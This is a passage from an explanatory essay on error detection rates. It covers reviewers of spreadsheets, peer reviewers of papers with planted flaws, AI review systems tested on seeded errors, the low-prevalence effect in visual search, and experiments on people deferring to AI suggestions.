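The same reasoning suggests that a spreadsheet reviewer should read the model to understand it before looking for errors. Software inspections usually begin similarly, with a meeting where the author explains the program and its requirements. However, an author who has misunderstood the requirements may pass the misunderstanding on to the reviewers.

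### Medical papers with planted flaws

Scientific journals ask other researchers, called peer reviewers, to assess a paper before publication. Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses with its authors' permission, and sent it to 420 reviewers. They received 221 reports. The median reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five, according to the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997).

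Godlee and her colleagues also hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither change made a significant difference. One group didn't know they were part of a study and did about as well as the rest, so knowing about the test doesn't seem to have made people much more careful. In two other trials in the same collection, hiding the authors' names didn't significantly improve editors' ratings of review quality.

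A larger trial at the British Medical Journal (BMJ) tested whether training improved peer review. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of randomised trials. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. They all received the first paper before any training and found an average of 2.58 of its nine major errors (29%).

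After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a control group got no training. The second paper followed two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

| Major errors found, out of nine | No training | Home study | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |

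On the second paper, training raised the average number of errors found by almost one, but the trained reviewers still missed about six of the nine. On the third, the trained groups' lead was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment for their earlier scores and for the number of comparisons. Both trained groups found slightly more errors than before, but the untrained group improved by more. Since the papers may have differed in difficulty, it is hard to say how much of the training's effect wore off.

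Training had a clearer effect on reviewers' recommendations. On the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained reviewers. All three papers in the trial deserved rejection, so it can't show whether training improved reviewers' judgment or just made them more likely to reject any paper.

About four in five trained reviewers expected their reviews to improve. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, examined ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded only that training may slightly improve how well they detect errors.

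Longer training may help more. In an analysis of 286 pairs of reviews, also in the 1997 collection, reviewers with training in epidemiology or statistics scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher than those without it. But people who choose such training may also differ in other ways.

### Whether journal reviewers stop early

A journal reviewer needs to find only enough flaws to advise the editor. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer of a BMJ paper with eight planted errors recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted. An experimenter would score that as three out of eight. Schroter's team acknowledged that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper.

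But early stopping can't explain all the misses. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) found that reviewers who didn't reject the papers reported fewer errors than those who did. The most frequently reported error was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected each paper mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of the others. A reviewer who thinks a paper might be publishable has good reason to report a flaw that serious.

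Reviewers also differed a great deal in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had had the same chance of finding a given error, and finding one had not affected the chance of finding another, it would have been at most 1.4. The extra spread could come from differences in skill, effort or how soon people stopped.

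*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that reviewers in trials of this kind found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. This is roughly half the rate for people checking spreadsheets alone, but the spreadsheet reviewers had instructions to find every error. Schroter's reviewers also worked unpaid, on topics outside their own fields. The figures better indicate how many errors an ordinary review will report than how many a reviewer could find.

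The experiments on scientific papers are the closest of these to the review of a contract or business report, where the reader also has to judge whether an argument holds and whether anything is missing. But a lawyer who must account for every clause may search more thoroughly than an unpaid reviewer, so the detection rates could be quite different.

### Papers reviewed by AI systems

Researchers now use planted errors to test AI reviewers, which can show whether AI misses the same errors as people. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 systems or configurations. The best found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the 11 found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. One was a deleted statement that the paper's authors had reported all their measures and exclusions.

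This is good evidence that omissions are hard to detect, but Litvak's method also made them prominent in the test. His first set of errors was too easy to find, so he revised it over several rounds and learned that he had to delete text to make the test difficult. He doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so the paper gives no detection rate for them.

In finding the 71 errors, the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were correct. An editor would have to read them all to find the ones that mattered.

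Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made a subtle, a clear and a blatant version of each type of error. A subtle citation error might slightly misquote a value from another paper, while a blatant one might reverse that paper's conclusion. Most of the AI systems found more of the blatant errors. On clean copies of the papers, most systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

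On the astrophysics papers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 80% of the numerical errors, 76% of the mathematical errors and 18% of the citation errors. A system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers found 47% of the citation errors, the most of any system. On the machine-learning papers, the best systems found about 60% of the citation errors without having to retrieve anything, apparently because the models already contained more information about that literature.

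Both experiments used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Newer models have since replaced them and may well score higher, but the difference between the two fields is still informative. A false claim about another paper can look reasonable, and a reviewer can detect it only by knowing or consulting that paper.

### Copying data and entering it twice

Reviewers can check copied data against the original, which should make errors easier to find. Many of Angosta's students corrected every error when they checked a spreadsheet this way. But comparing hundreds of numbers by eye is tedious, and a mistyped one rarely looks wrong.

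Panko recommends entering all the data twice and having the computer highlight any differences, a method that data-processing departments used long before spreadsheets. Someone then checks the source to see which entry is right.

Suppose a person copies 1,000 numbers and gets one in 200 wrong, which is at the high end of Panko's range for simple mechanical actions. The copy will contain about five errors. A reviewer who finds 85% of them will miss 0.75 on average. In Anderson's spreadsheet experiment, only 32% of people found a typing error in the data. At that rate, the reviewer will miss more than three on average.

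If a second person independently enters the same 1,000 numbers with the same error rate, the chance that both get a particular number wrong is one in 200 × 200, or one in 40,000. Both would get the same number wrong about once in 40 such tables, and the computer would miss the error only if they had typed the same wrong figure.

Double entry works so well because nobody has to notice that a number looks wrong. The second person never sees the first person's entry, so it can't mislead them, and a computer compares the two entries, so fatigue doesn't cause missed differences. A reviewer who reads the copy before the original already has the wrong figure in mind, and may read the original carelessly because the copy seems plausible.

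The calculation relies on Panko's assumption that slips are random. But both people's wrong entries will match if they both read a badly written 7 as a 1, if the source is wrong, or if unclear instructions lead them both to copy the wrong column.

Many errors in copied data aren't typing errors. Staff of the Immune Epitope Database, which collects findings on the immune system, extract data from published papers, and a second person reviews the result. *A behind‐the‐scenes tour of the IEDB curation process* describes an analysis of 97 of these reviews, which identified 192 problems.

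| Problem | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data recorded wrongly or against the database's rules | 102 | 53% |
| Data in the paper that nobody had recorded | 74 | 39% |
| Typing and copying errors | 10 | 5% |
| Duplicates | 6 | 3% |

These were natural errors, so the number the reviewers missed is unknown. Retyping the finished records would have helped with very few of the 192. To find the missing data, a second person would have to extract everything from the paper again without seeing the first person's work.

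The same approach can be used to check a whole spreadsheet. In Panko's wall experiment, 11 of the 72 students forgot that the crew had two members. If one of those 11 had compared results with another student chosen at random, there would have been only a 14% chance that the other had made the same mistake. The comparison would have revealed a problem about 86% of the time, even though no cell in the first student's sheet looked wrong.

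The drawback is the extra work of building the whole sheet again and investigating disagreements. Since 27 of the 72 sheets had a wrong result, around six in ten pairs would disagree. Two builders with the same training may also share more mistaken beliefs than two students chosen at random.

### How detection varies with the type of error

In most of these experiments, people find surface errors most often, errors of meaning less often and missing content least often. Panko's rough detection rates for spreadsheets are 85% to 99% for slips in typing or pointing to a cell, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and close to zero for omissions and other faults in the overall model. AI reviewers show a partly similar pattern.

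| Material | Easier to find | Harder to find |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Misspellings that form no word, 85–95% | Misspellings that form another word, about 70% |
| Small spreadsheets, Galletta's first experiment | Mechanical errors, 65% | Logic errors, 46% |
| Astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | Numerical errors, 80% | Citation errors, 18% |
| Psychology papers, all of Litvak's AI systems together | 93 errors that at least one system found | Seven omissions that no system found |

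Panko's range of detection rates for slips looks too high for reviewers in general. It draws on studies of people building spreadsheets as well as checking them, and builders catch many slips as they work. In his 1999 experiment on checking, detection rates approached 90% only for mechanical errors in short formulas.

Some results reverse the usual order, in which reviewers find typing errors more often than errors of meaning. Anderson's participants found the variable missing from a formula more often than the typing error in the data, and Bishop and McDaid's professionals corrected most of the formula errors but few of the misspellings. Schroter's reviewers most often noticed a fundamental flaw in how the study assigned its patients. This is an error of meaning, but medical researchers know to look for it.

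Contradictions between two parts of a document can be very hard to find, even though the document contains all the evidence. An editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a clinical trial report with 39 discrepancies and says 260 readers missed 95% of them. Each statement may look reasonable by itself, so a reader has to remember one while reading the other.

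Reviewers and editors can also notice missing content when they know what a paper should contain. The Immune Epitope Database's reviewers found 74 cases of missing data because they had the original papers. Purcell and Davidoff, also in the 1997 collection, examined 206 changes made to seven medical papers during review and editing. They attributed 46% of the changes to missing information and 7% to inaccuracies. These figures cover only the problems people found, so they aren't detection rates.

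Medical journals have tried to make that knowledge explicit with reporting guidelines, which list what each type of study must describe. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a pilot trial with trainee doctors, created some of its planted errors by breaking such guidelines. Experimenters can use these lists as an answer key for omissions, and reviewers can check papers against them. But Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on reporting checklists probably had little or no effect on how complete the papers were.

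## Whether laboratory rates hold for real workbooks

### Errors that people really made

The average detection rate of about 60% comes from planted errors, which may be easier to find than the errors people make by accident. In a study by Aurigemma and Panko, students looked for accidental errors in income statements that other students had built, and found 54 of 97, or 56%.

The inspectors found 39 of the 81 planning errors (48%), where the builder's idea was wrong, and 11 of the 16 execution errors (69%). Those counts add up to 50, not 54. Aurigemma and Panko mention four errors that they couldn't classify, and the inspectors may have found those too. Without those four, the overall rate would be 52%.

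Both figures are slightly below 60%, but the mix of errors can explain the gap. About five-sixths of the natural errors were planning errors, which are harder to find. If people found logic and mechanical errors at the same rates as Galletta's first group, they would find 49% of a similar mix. People therefore seem to find natural errors about as often as planted errors of the same kind. Automated checkers did far worse than people on these errors.

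The experiment still differs from office work in most other ways. The builders were students solving a written problem with one right answer, and the inspectors were students too. Researchers who study spreadsheets that organisations use have no answer key.

### What audits of working spreadsheets can show

In a field audit, someone examines a spreadsheet that an organisation has built for its own use. Panko brings together six sets of these audits, covering 85 spreadsheets. The auditors typically spent several days on each spreadsheet. They found errors in 80 of the 85, or 94%.

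| Auditor | Spreadsheets | With errors | What the auditor reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks, at NYNEX | 1 | 100% | Errors that a team of three found cell by cell |
| Coopers & Lybrand, an accounting firm | 23 | 91% | Results wrong by at least 5% |
| KPMG, an accounting firm | 22 | 91% | "Major" errors |
| Lukasik | 2 | 100% | Errors that came to light when he rebuilt the model in another program |
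| Butler, of the UK tax authority | 7 | 86% | Errors large enough to require more tax |
| Lawrence and Lee, of the consultancy Mercer | 30 | 100% | Issues that auditors raised on the first version |

Finding one real error shows that a spreadsheet was wrong, even if the audit missed others, so the 94% should be a minimum for these 85 spreadsheets. But Powell and colleagues note that several of the audits are unpublished and that most give little detail on what counted as an error. They add that Lawrence and Lee's auditors saw early drafts, which the builders revised six times on average before finishing.

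Leaving out those 30 drafts lowers the figure only to 50 out of 55, or 91%. The average cell error rate depends much more on them. In an earlier summary, Panko put it at 5.2% across 43 spreadsheets, but it falls to 1.3% across the 13 that remain without the drafts.

The definition of an error can change the result even more. Davies and Ikin audited 19 spreadsheets in 1987 and found major errors in four (21%), but only five had no faults of any kind. In his first set of audits, from 1992, Butler found errors in just 11% of 273 spreadsheets, because he counted only errors that increased the tax due. Those 273 make up almost three quarters of an older collection of 367 spreadsheets, 24% of which had errors according to Panko.

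Yet Butler found errors in six of seven spreadsheets in 2000 with the same narrow definition, so the choice of spreadsheets and the auditing method must matter too. Words like "serious" don't help much, because KPMG reported major errors in 91% of its spreadsheets, while consultants Panko interviewed in 2003 said about 5% of spreadsheets had serious ones.

The audited spreadsheets may also be unrepresentative, because an organisation that pays for an audit may choose its largest or most worrying models. The audits therefore can't give a reliable figure for spreadsheets in general, but they do make it hard to believe that large working spreadsheets are usually free of errors. Aurigemma and Panko (2014), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection*, count nine studies since 1995 that found errors in 84% of 163 spreadsheets.

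None of this shows what share of the errors the auditors found. Panko notes that no audit had several people inspect the same spreadsheet separately, which would have made it possible to estimate how many errors remained. Even a careless auditor will find an error in most bad spreadsheets. An auditor with a 20% chance of finding each error will find at least one in 99% of spreadsheets that contain 20 errors, but will miss an average of 16 errors in each.

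### Inspections of a week and of three hours

Panko estimates that the intensive inspections took about one person-week each. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes much quicker audits of 50 working spreadsheets, averaging 3.25 hours each. The auditors were students and recent graduates with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours of training. They used two checking programs before reading the remaining formulas and couldn't consult the people who had built the spreadsheets. They found errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets, which is also 94%.

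Panko argues that the shorter audits missed more. Three of the intensively inspected spreadsheets had cell error rates of 1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5%, but he puts the rate in the shorter audits at 0.9%. He excludes hard-coding, the practice of typing a number into a formula, because it need not make the result wrong. (The published totals give 1.0%.)

However, these rates may not be comparable. Apart from hard-coding, Powell's auditors found 301 separate errors, many of which the builders had copied into other cells. Counting each error once, instead of once per cell, lowers the rate from 1.0% to 0.1% of all formulas. Unless the other auditors treated copies the same way, the difference between 0.9% and 1.2% does not show which auditors missed more errors.

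Whether three hours was long enough also depends on how many of the formulas were copies. The median workbook had 1,294 formulas, which would take 13 hours to read at 100 an hour, the pace Panko recommends for program code. But the median number of distinct formulas was 105 by one checking program's count and 193 by the other's, and reading those would take only one or two hours. The auditors may therefore have had time to read every distinct formula in a typical workbook, but they did not in the largest ones. The highest count of distinct formulas was 1,685 by one program and 4,081 by the other, which would take 17 to 41 hours to read, and no audit lasted longer than 15.3 hours.

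The mix of error types they found is better evidence that they missed some errors. Only 13 of the 301 errors, or 4%, were omissions. In Panko's experiments on building spreadsheets, omissions made up 31% of the errors on one task and more than half on another. Professional builders may forget less than students do, and Powell's team counted as omissions only factors missing from a formula. But an auditor who had never spoken to the builder would have had little chance of noticing that a whole cost was missing from the model.

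Firms that inspect spreadsheets commercially spend much longer than laboratory reviewers do. Aurigemma and Panko report an average of about 50 hours per person, with teams of three to five, and cite 25 to 75 hours for moderate-sized spreadsheets at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Amsterdam. Powell and colleagues concluded that an effective audit was possible in five to ten hours. Nobody has measured the detection rate of either approach on a working spreadsheet.

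### How work differs from the experiments

Without such a measurement, the best option is to consider how each difference between the laboratory and the office is likely to change the detection rate. The larger size of real workbooks probably lowers it. Most experimenters used one to three worksheets, whereas the median workbook in Powell's sample had five and the largest had more than 63,000 formulas. In a survey that Panko cites, the average model had 6,000 cells. Reviewers of a large workbook will probably open a smaller share of the cells and will more often have to follow a calculation from one sheet to another, which gave Bishop and McDaid's professionals a lot of trouble. Copied formulas reduce the work, but the reviewer still has to check that the copies are right.

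Professional reviewers probably have a slightly higher detection rate than students. Bishop and McDaid's professionals did better than their students, although Anderson's experienced users, who reviewed a different sheet, did worse than most student groups.

Reviewers may find more or fewer errors in real workbooks than in the laboratory, depending on their subject knowledge. Experimenters usually choose problems that need little of it, while a working model may depend on tax rules or engineering. A colleague from the same department might find more logic errors than a student in an experiment, and an outside auditor might find fewer. The US Army Corps of Engineers ran into legal trouble when opponents of its projects found errors in its models. It now requires a team that includes both subject experts and software or spreadsheet specialists to inspect each new model. Each inspection takes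 a few hundred hours.

Reviewers at work can also question the person who built the spreadsheet, which most participants in experiments can't do. Hicks's team began with the builder's explanation of each part of the spreadsheet, and most of the errors it found were logic errors. Panko also describes a 2000 experiment by Joseph that confirmed an introductory meeting helps people inspect spreadsheets, especially when the logic is complex. If the builder has left and there is no description of what the model should calculate, the reviewer is worse off than a participant who has the written problem.

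Errors in a working spreadsheet may also be harder to find because users have already caught the easy ones, such as a total that is obviously too large. Powell and colleagues suggest that spreadsheets may improve over time as people find errors in them.

Participants in an experiment have good reason to expect errors, which probably makes them more persistent. Aurigemma and Panko's students did almost as well without knowing whether their sheets had any errors, but anyone in a study about finding errors is likely to expect some.

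Researchers haven't measured most of these effects, so the combined effect is unknown. For a large workbook whose builder isn't available, 60% is more likely to be too high than too low. A colleague who knows the subject and checks a small sheet with the builder's help could well do better than 60%.

### When the target is rare

Errors are also more common in seeded experiments than in some kinds of real review. A person who approves well-made workbooks may see many in a row with no important error. Psychologists have studied the effect of rare targets in visual search, where people look for a particular kind of item in a picture. Airport screeners and radiologists look for rare targets as part of their jobs. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a figure of three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

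In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the same effect with letters, driving hazards and medical images.

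Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in a clinical setting, but 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancers were common.

One kind of target can be rare even when targets in general are not. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, gives the example of architectural distortion, a sign of breast cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from an airport-security game with 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items were different objects from the common ones, so some may also have been harder to recognise.

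People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* cites eye-tracking studies showing that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. They also require stronger evidence before they report anything.

A small calculation shows how much that second change can matter. Suppose a searcher gives each image a suspicion score, which averages 0 for clean images and 3 for images with a target, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If the searcher reports every image that scores above 1.5, they will miss 7% of the targets and raise a false alarm on 7% of the clean images. Raising the threshold to 2.5 doesn't change how well they can tell the two kinds of image apart, but they will now miss 31% of the targets and raise a false alarm on 0.6% of the clean images.

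Raising the threshold is often sensible when targets are rare. In 1,000 images with ten targets, the lower threshold produces about 66 false alarms and one miss, and the higher one produces six false alarms and three misses. The lower threshold is better only if a miss does more than about 25 times as much harm as a false alarm, as may well be the case when the miss is a cancer or a wrong figure in a large bid.

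The evidence for this shift is strong. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one. The standardised effect was 1.80, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. People's ability to distinguish targets from other items did not change detectably, and experts showed about the same shift as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average may be lower.

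### Feedback and consequences

Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was 0.97 larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. That difference is more than half the size of the average effect. With constant feedback, people learn that nearly every image is clean and come to expect to find nothing. Spreadsheet reviewers rarely get any feedback, which suggests that rarity would affect them less than it affects people in many of these experiments.

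In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start to count borderline cases as targets when targets become rare. A reviewer who finds no real errors might similarly begin to report harmless style issues, though this shift has not appeared reliably in search tasks.

Wolfe's group also tried several ways of reducing the misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and that this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test images into breast screening worked no better than having two people read each image.

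At work, a missed error can lose money or get someone fired, so reviewers there might be more careful than volunteers. Kunar and colleagues tested several kinds of motivation on people with no medical training. Each group had 20 people, and each person searched 500 images, 20 of which contained a target. In one experiment, participants looked for a letter T among Ls, and the half who signed a pledge to search as well as they could missed fewer targets. In a second experiment, with mammograms, the pledge made no detectable difference.

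The people who signed had also read a statement about the importance of finding rare targets, so even the benefit in the letter search may not have come from the signature. In another experiment, people who read that their work might help save lives missed fewer cancers than people who read a neutral text, with no detectable increase in false alarms. Falsely telling people that they were missing about 40% of the cancers, twice the usual share, also reduced misses but increased false alarms.

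Higher stakes therefore probably improve detection somewhat. These experiments give little reason to think that asking for a signature does so by itself.

### What nobody has tested on spreadsheets

No spreadsheet experiment appears to have varied how often errors occur while keeping the errors the same. If rarity shifted reviewers' thresholds as much as it did for Wolfe's searchers, a detection rate of 60% would fall to about 24%. A shift half as large would lower it to 41%. These figures are only illustrative, because the effect on spreadsheet reviewers may be smaller or absent.

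Laboratory rates may not hold for real workbooks, partly because spreadsheet reviewers work more slowly than people in laboratory searches. Kunar and colleagues discarded the few responses that took longer than ten seconds, whereas Bishop and McDaid's professionals spent 28 minutes on one workbook. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that many misses in rare-target searches were hasty key presses, which people could correct if they had the chance. Spreadsheet reviewers have that chance because they can always go back to a cell.

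It's also unclear whether spreadsheet errors count as rare. Few cells contain errors, even in bad workbooks such as the one that Hicks's team inspected. But the workbooks in nearly every experiment contain errors, as do most large real workbooks, according to the audits. The experiments may already include much of the effect of rarity if reviewers' expectations depend on how many cells are wrong, but they include almost none of it if those expectations depend on how many workbooks are wrong.

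Existing results weakly suggest that reviewers' detection rate falls little when a sheet has only a few errors. Galletta's reviewers found about the same share of errors in sheets with at most two as in a sheet with eight, and Aurigemma and Panko's students did as well in sheets with about two each. But these reviewers had not just checked a long series of clean sheets. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations affect a search differently when people form them from experience instead of from instructions. A reviewer who has approved 50 good workbooks may therefore search the next one less thoroughly, even after a reminder that it could contain an error.

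## Experiments on people checking AI output

Reviewers may also accept work without enough checking because a machine produced it. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and they studied it long before today's AI systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 flight study by Skitka and colleagues, in which people with an automated aid cross-checked less and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. It also describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

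Reviewers could find fewer errors in AI work than in human work either because they check AI work less carefully or because its errors are harder to see. Many experiments can't separate these explanations, because they count the errors people miss in AI output without giving anyone comparable human work to check.

### Checking values against company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people in the United States check figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a sentence giving the company's emissions, "according to the AI", for one year and one scope (direct emissions, emissions from the electricity it buys, or emissions elsewhere in its supply chain). The person had to say whether the value was correct.

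The researchers wrote the values themselves instead of using AI output, and planted errors like those that language models had made on such tables in earlier work. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value. Participants were right about 67% of the time, compared with 43% for someone who accepted every value and 57% for someone who rejected every value.

| Planted error | Share caught |
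|---|---|
| Altered digits | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Value that broke the rules of the task | 31% |

People could catch the first two kinds by comparing the value with the table. To catch the third, they had to apply rules, for example that a value must cover the whole company and must not be a percentage. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so nobody had to remember them.

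The gap resembles the one between mechanical and logic errors in spreadsheets. But each rate comes from very few tables, and Beck and colleagues think two of the ten were unusually difficult. One was a BlackBerry table where the suggested value was correct but only 21% of people accepted it. To judge it, they needed to know about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. A lack of subject knowledge can therefore lead people to reject correct values as well as miss errors.

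People caught about 67% of the errors on average, if the four wrong values were one with altered digits, one from the wrong year, one from the wrong scope and one that broke the rules. That rate is near the top of the range for planted errors in spreadsheets, but comparing one value with one table is a much smaller job than checking a workbook.

Experts caught fewer errors on a task that needed more judgement. In *EduPanel* (2026), they reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of the ratings that were two points off and 55% of those four points off.

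### The effort of correcting, early impressions and a bonus

Beck and colleagues changed three things about the task, assigning people at random to one of the eight possible combinations.

Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to reject it. Those who had to type rejected fewer values, missing more errors but also raising fewer false alarms. Survey respondents similarly learn to avoid answers that lead to further questions.

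In the preprint's simple comparison, people who had to type the right value were slightly more accurate than those who did not, at 68% against 66%, a difference that chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. In a statistical model that also accounted for demographics, attitudes and time spent, accuracy did not differ between the groups. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so both comparisons are fair, and the effect on accuracy was small at most.

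Accuracy can rise even when reviewers miss more errors. Suppose the extra typing made people reject 5 percentage points fewer of the wrong values and 10 points fewer of the correct ones. With four wrong values and three correct ones, accuracy would rise by 1.4 points. The BlackBerry table may have contributed a lot to the real result, since anything that made people reluctant to reject values would have raised their scores on it.

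In the abstract of the *Harvard Data Science Review* version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) report that people made fewer corrections and accepted more errors, but do not mention the fall in false alarms. For someone about to rely on the numbers, the extra missed errors probably matter more than the fall in false alarms. The preprint suggests having one group judge the values and another correct them. On a spreadsheet, this would mean letting reviewers mark a suspicious cell without having to repair it. Aurigemma and Panko allowed this, but Bishop and McDaid did not.

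The second change was whether the AI's values in the first three tables were all correct or all wrong. This made no clear difference to how people judged the other seven tables. But three is a small number, so the result is weak evidence about reviewers who have already seen dozens of good workbooks.

Finally, half of the participants were told that the most accurate 10% would receive a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 payment. The offer made no clear difference either. The bonus was worth only about 7.5 pence per person on average, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of larger rewards. Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants may already have been trying their best.

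### Attitudes to AI and time spent

Of the 2,784 participants, 1,230 had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they raised more false alarms. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

Sceptics had an advantage in this test because more than half of the values were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 72% of the errors and wrongly rejects 35% of the correct values, while an enthusiast catches 62% and wrongly rejects 30%. With the mix of correct and wrong values that Beck and colleagues used, the sceptic would be right 69% of the time and the enthusiast 65%. If only one value in 20 were wrong, the sceptic would be right 65% of the time and the enthusiast 70%. The sceptic would still miss fewer errors, but would wrongly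 reject many more correct values.

The preprint's two analyses of time also gave conflicting results. The correlation between time spent and accuracy was negligible, at below 0.04. But in a comparison of four groups sorted by time spent, adjusted for other differences, the slower groups were more accurate. They caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. The results may conflict because a few people left the page open while doing something else. Their very long times could hide a relationship in the correlation but would have little effect on the group comparison.

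People chose their own pace, so neither analysis shows what would happen if they had to slow down. Haste doesn't seem to explain most of the misses, since people spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they judged correctly and on those they judged wrongly.

The experiment had no group that extracted the values without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions made people less accurate. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, where 410 participants labelled text for subjective qualities, some with AI suggestions and some without. Reviewing the suggestions could change which labels people chose, but it is hard to say whether the labels got worse because there was no single right answer.

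### Whether people check AI work less carefully

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with a list showing which of its five answers were correct and a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers changed only whether they attributed that mark to a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

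The suggested mark was always 5, which was wrong by three points. Half of the teachers graded work that had four correct answers and deserved 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. The rest graded work that had one correct answer and deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were from the correct mark.

| Suggested mark | Right mark | Average remaining error, human label | Average remaining error, AI label |
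|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Goulas and colleagues report that the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label, but only for the harsh marks. That figure depends on adjusting for the teachers' subject, region and other characteristics, which raises the difference in averages from 0.20 points (14%) to 0.30 points. The plausible range for the adjusted difference is 0.10 to 0.50 points, or about 8% to 36%.

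The label made no clear difference for the lenient marks, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.30 points in either direction. A combined analysis found that the label mattered significantly more for harsh marks than for lenient ones.

The label mattered less than the presence of a suggested mark. The teachers could have worked out the right mark by counting the correct answers, yet on average between 46% and 64% of the three-point error remained, even when they thought a colleague had suggested the mark. These figures aren't detection rates, since a teacher who changed the 5 to a 7 had noticed the problem but only partly corrected it. They do show that people can stay close to a wrong number even when the evidence against it is in front of them.

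The reason teachers deferred more to the harsh AI is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI seem more competent, but they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both scenarios. The teachers gave these ratings after marking the work, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou said that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant. This could be consistent with the finding that sceptics caught more errors in company reports, because Beck and colleagues compared sceptics with enthusiasts, whereas Goulas and colleagues compared teachers who saw different labels. Teachers could distrust AI on average and still defer to it on harsh marks, even if the most distrustful among them deferred least. Deference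 appeared stronger among teachers who were confident with technology, though the differences between groups of teachers were uncertain.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests the opposite. People rated the logic of comments, some of which contained fallacies. Among the 415 who correctly remembered who had supposedly written the comments, those who saw a human label gave the fallacies an average rating of 3.35, compared with 2.48 for those who saw an AI label and 2.35 for those who saw no label. Compared with no label, the human label made people more lenient and the AI label made little difference.

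The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025) reports that participants showed little bias when they chose job candidates without help, but followed a severely biased AI's choices around 90% of the time. No comparison group received the same recommendations from a human colleague, who might have been just as persuasive.

These experiments, none of which used a spreadsheet, give good evidence that a wrong suggestion biases people towards it. They don't establish that people are generally less careful with AI work than with human work, because the label had different effects on harsh marks, lenient marks and fallacies.

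### Whether errors in AI work are harder to see

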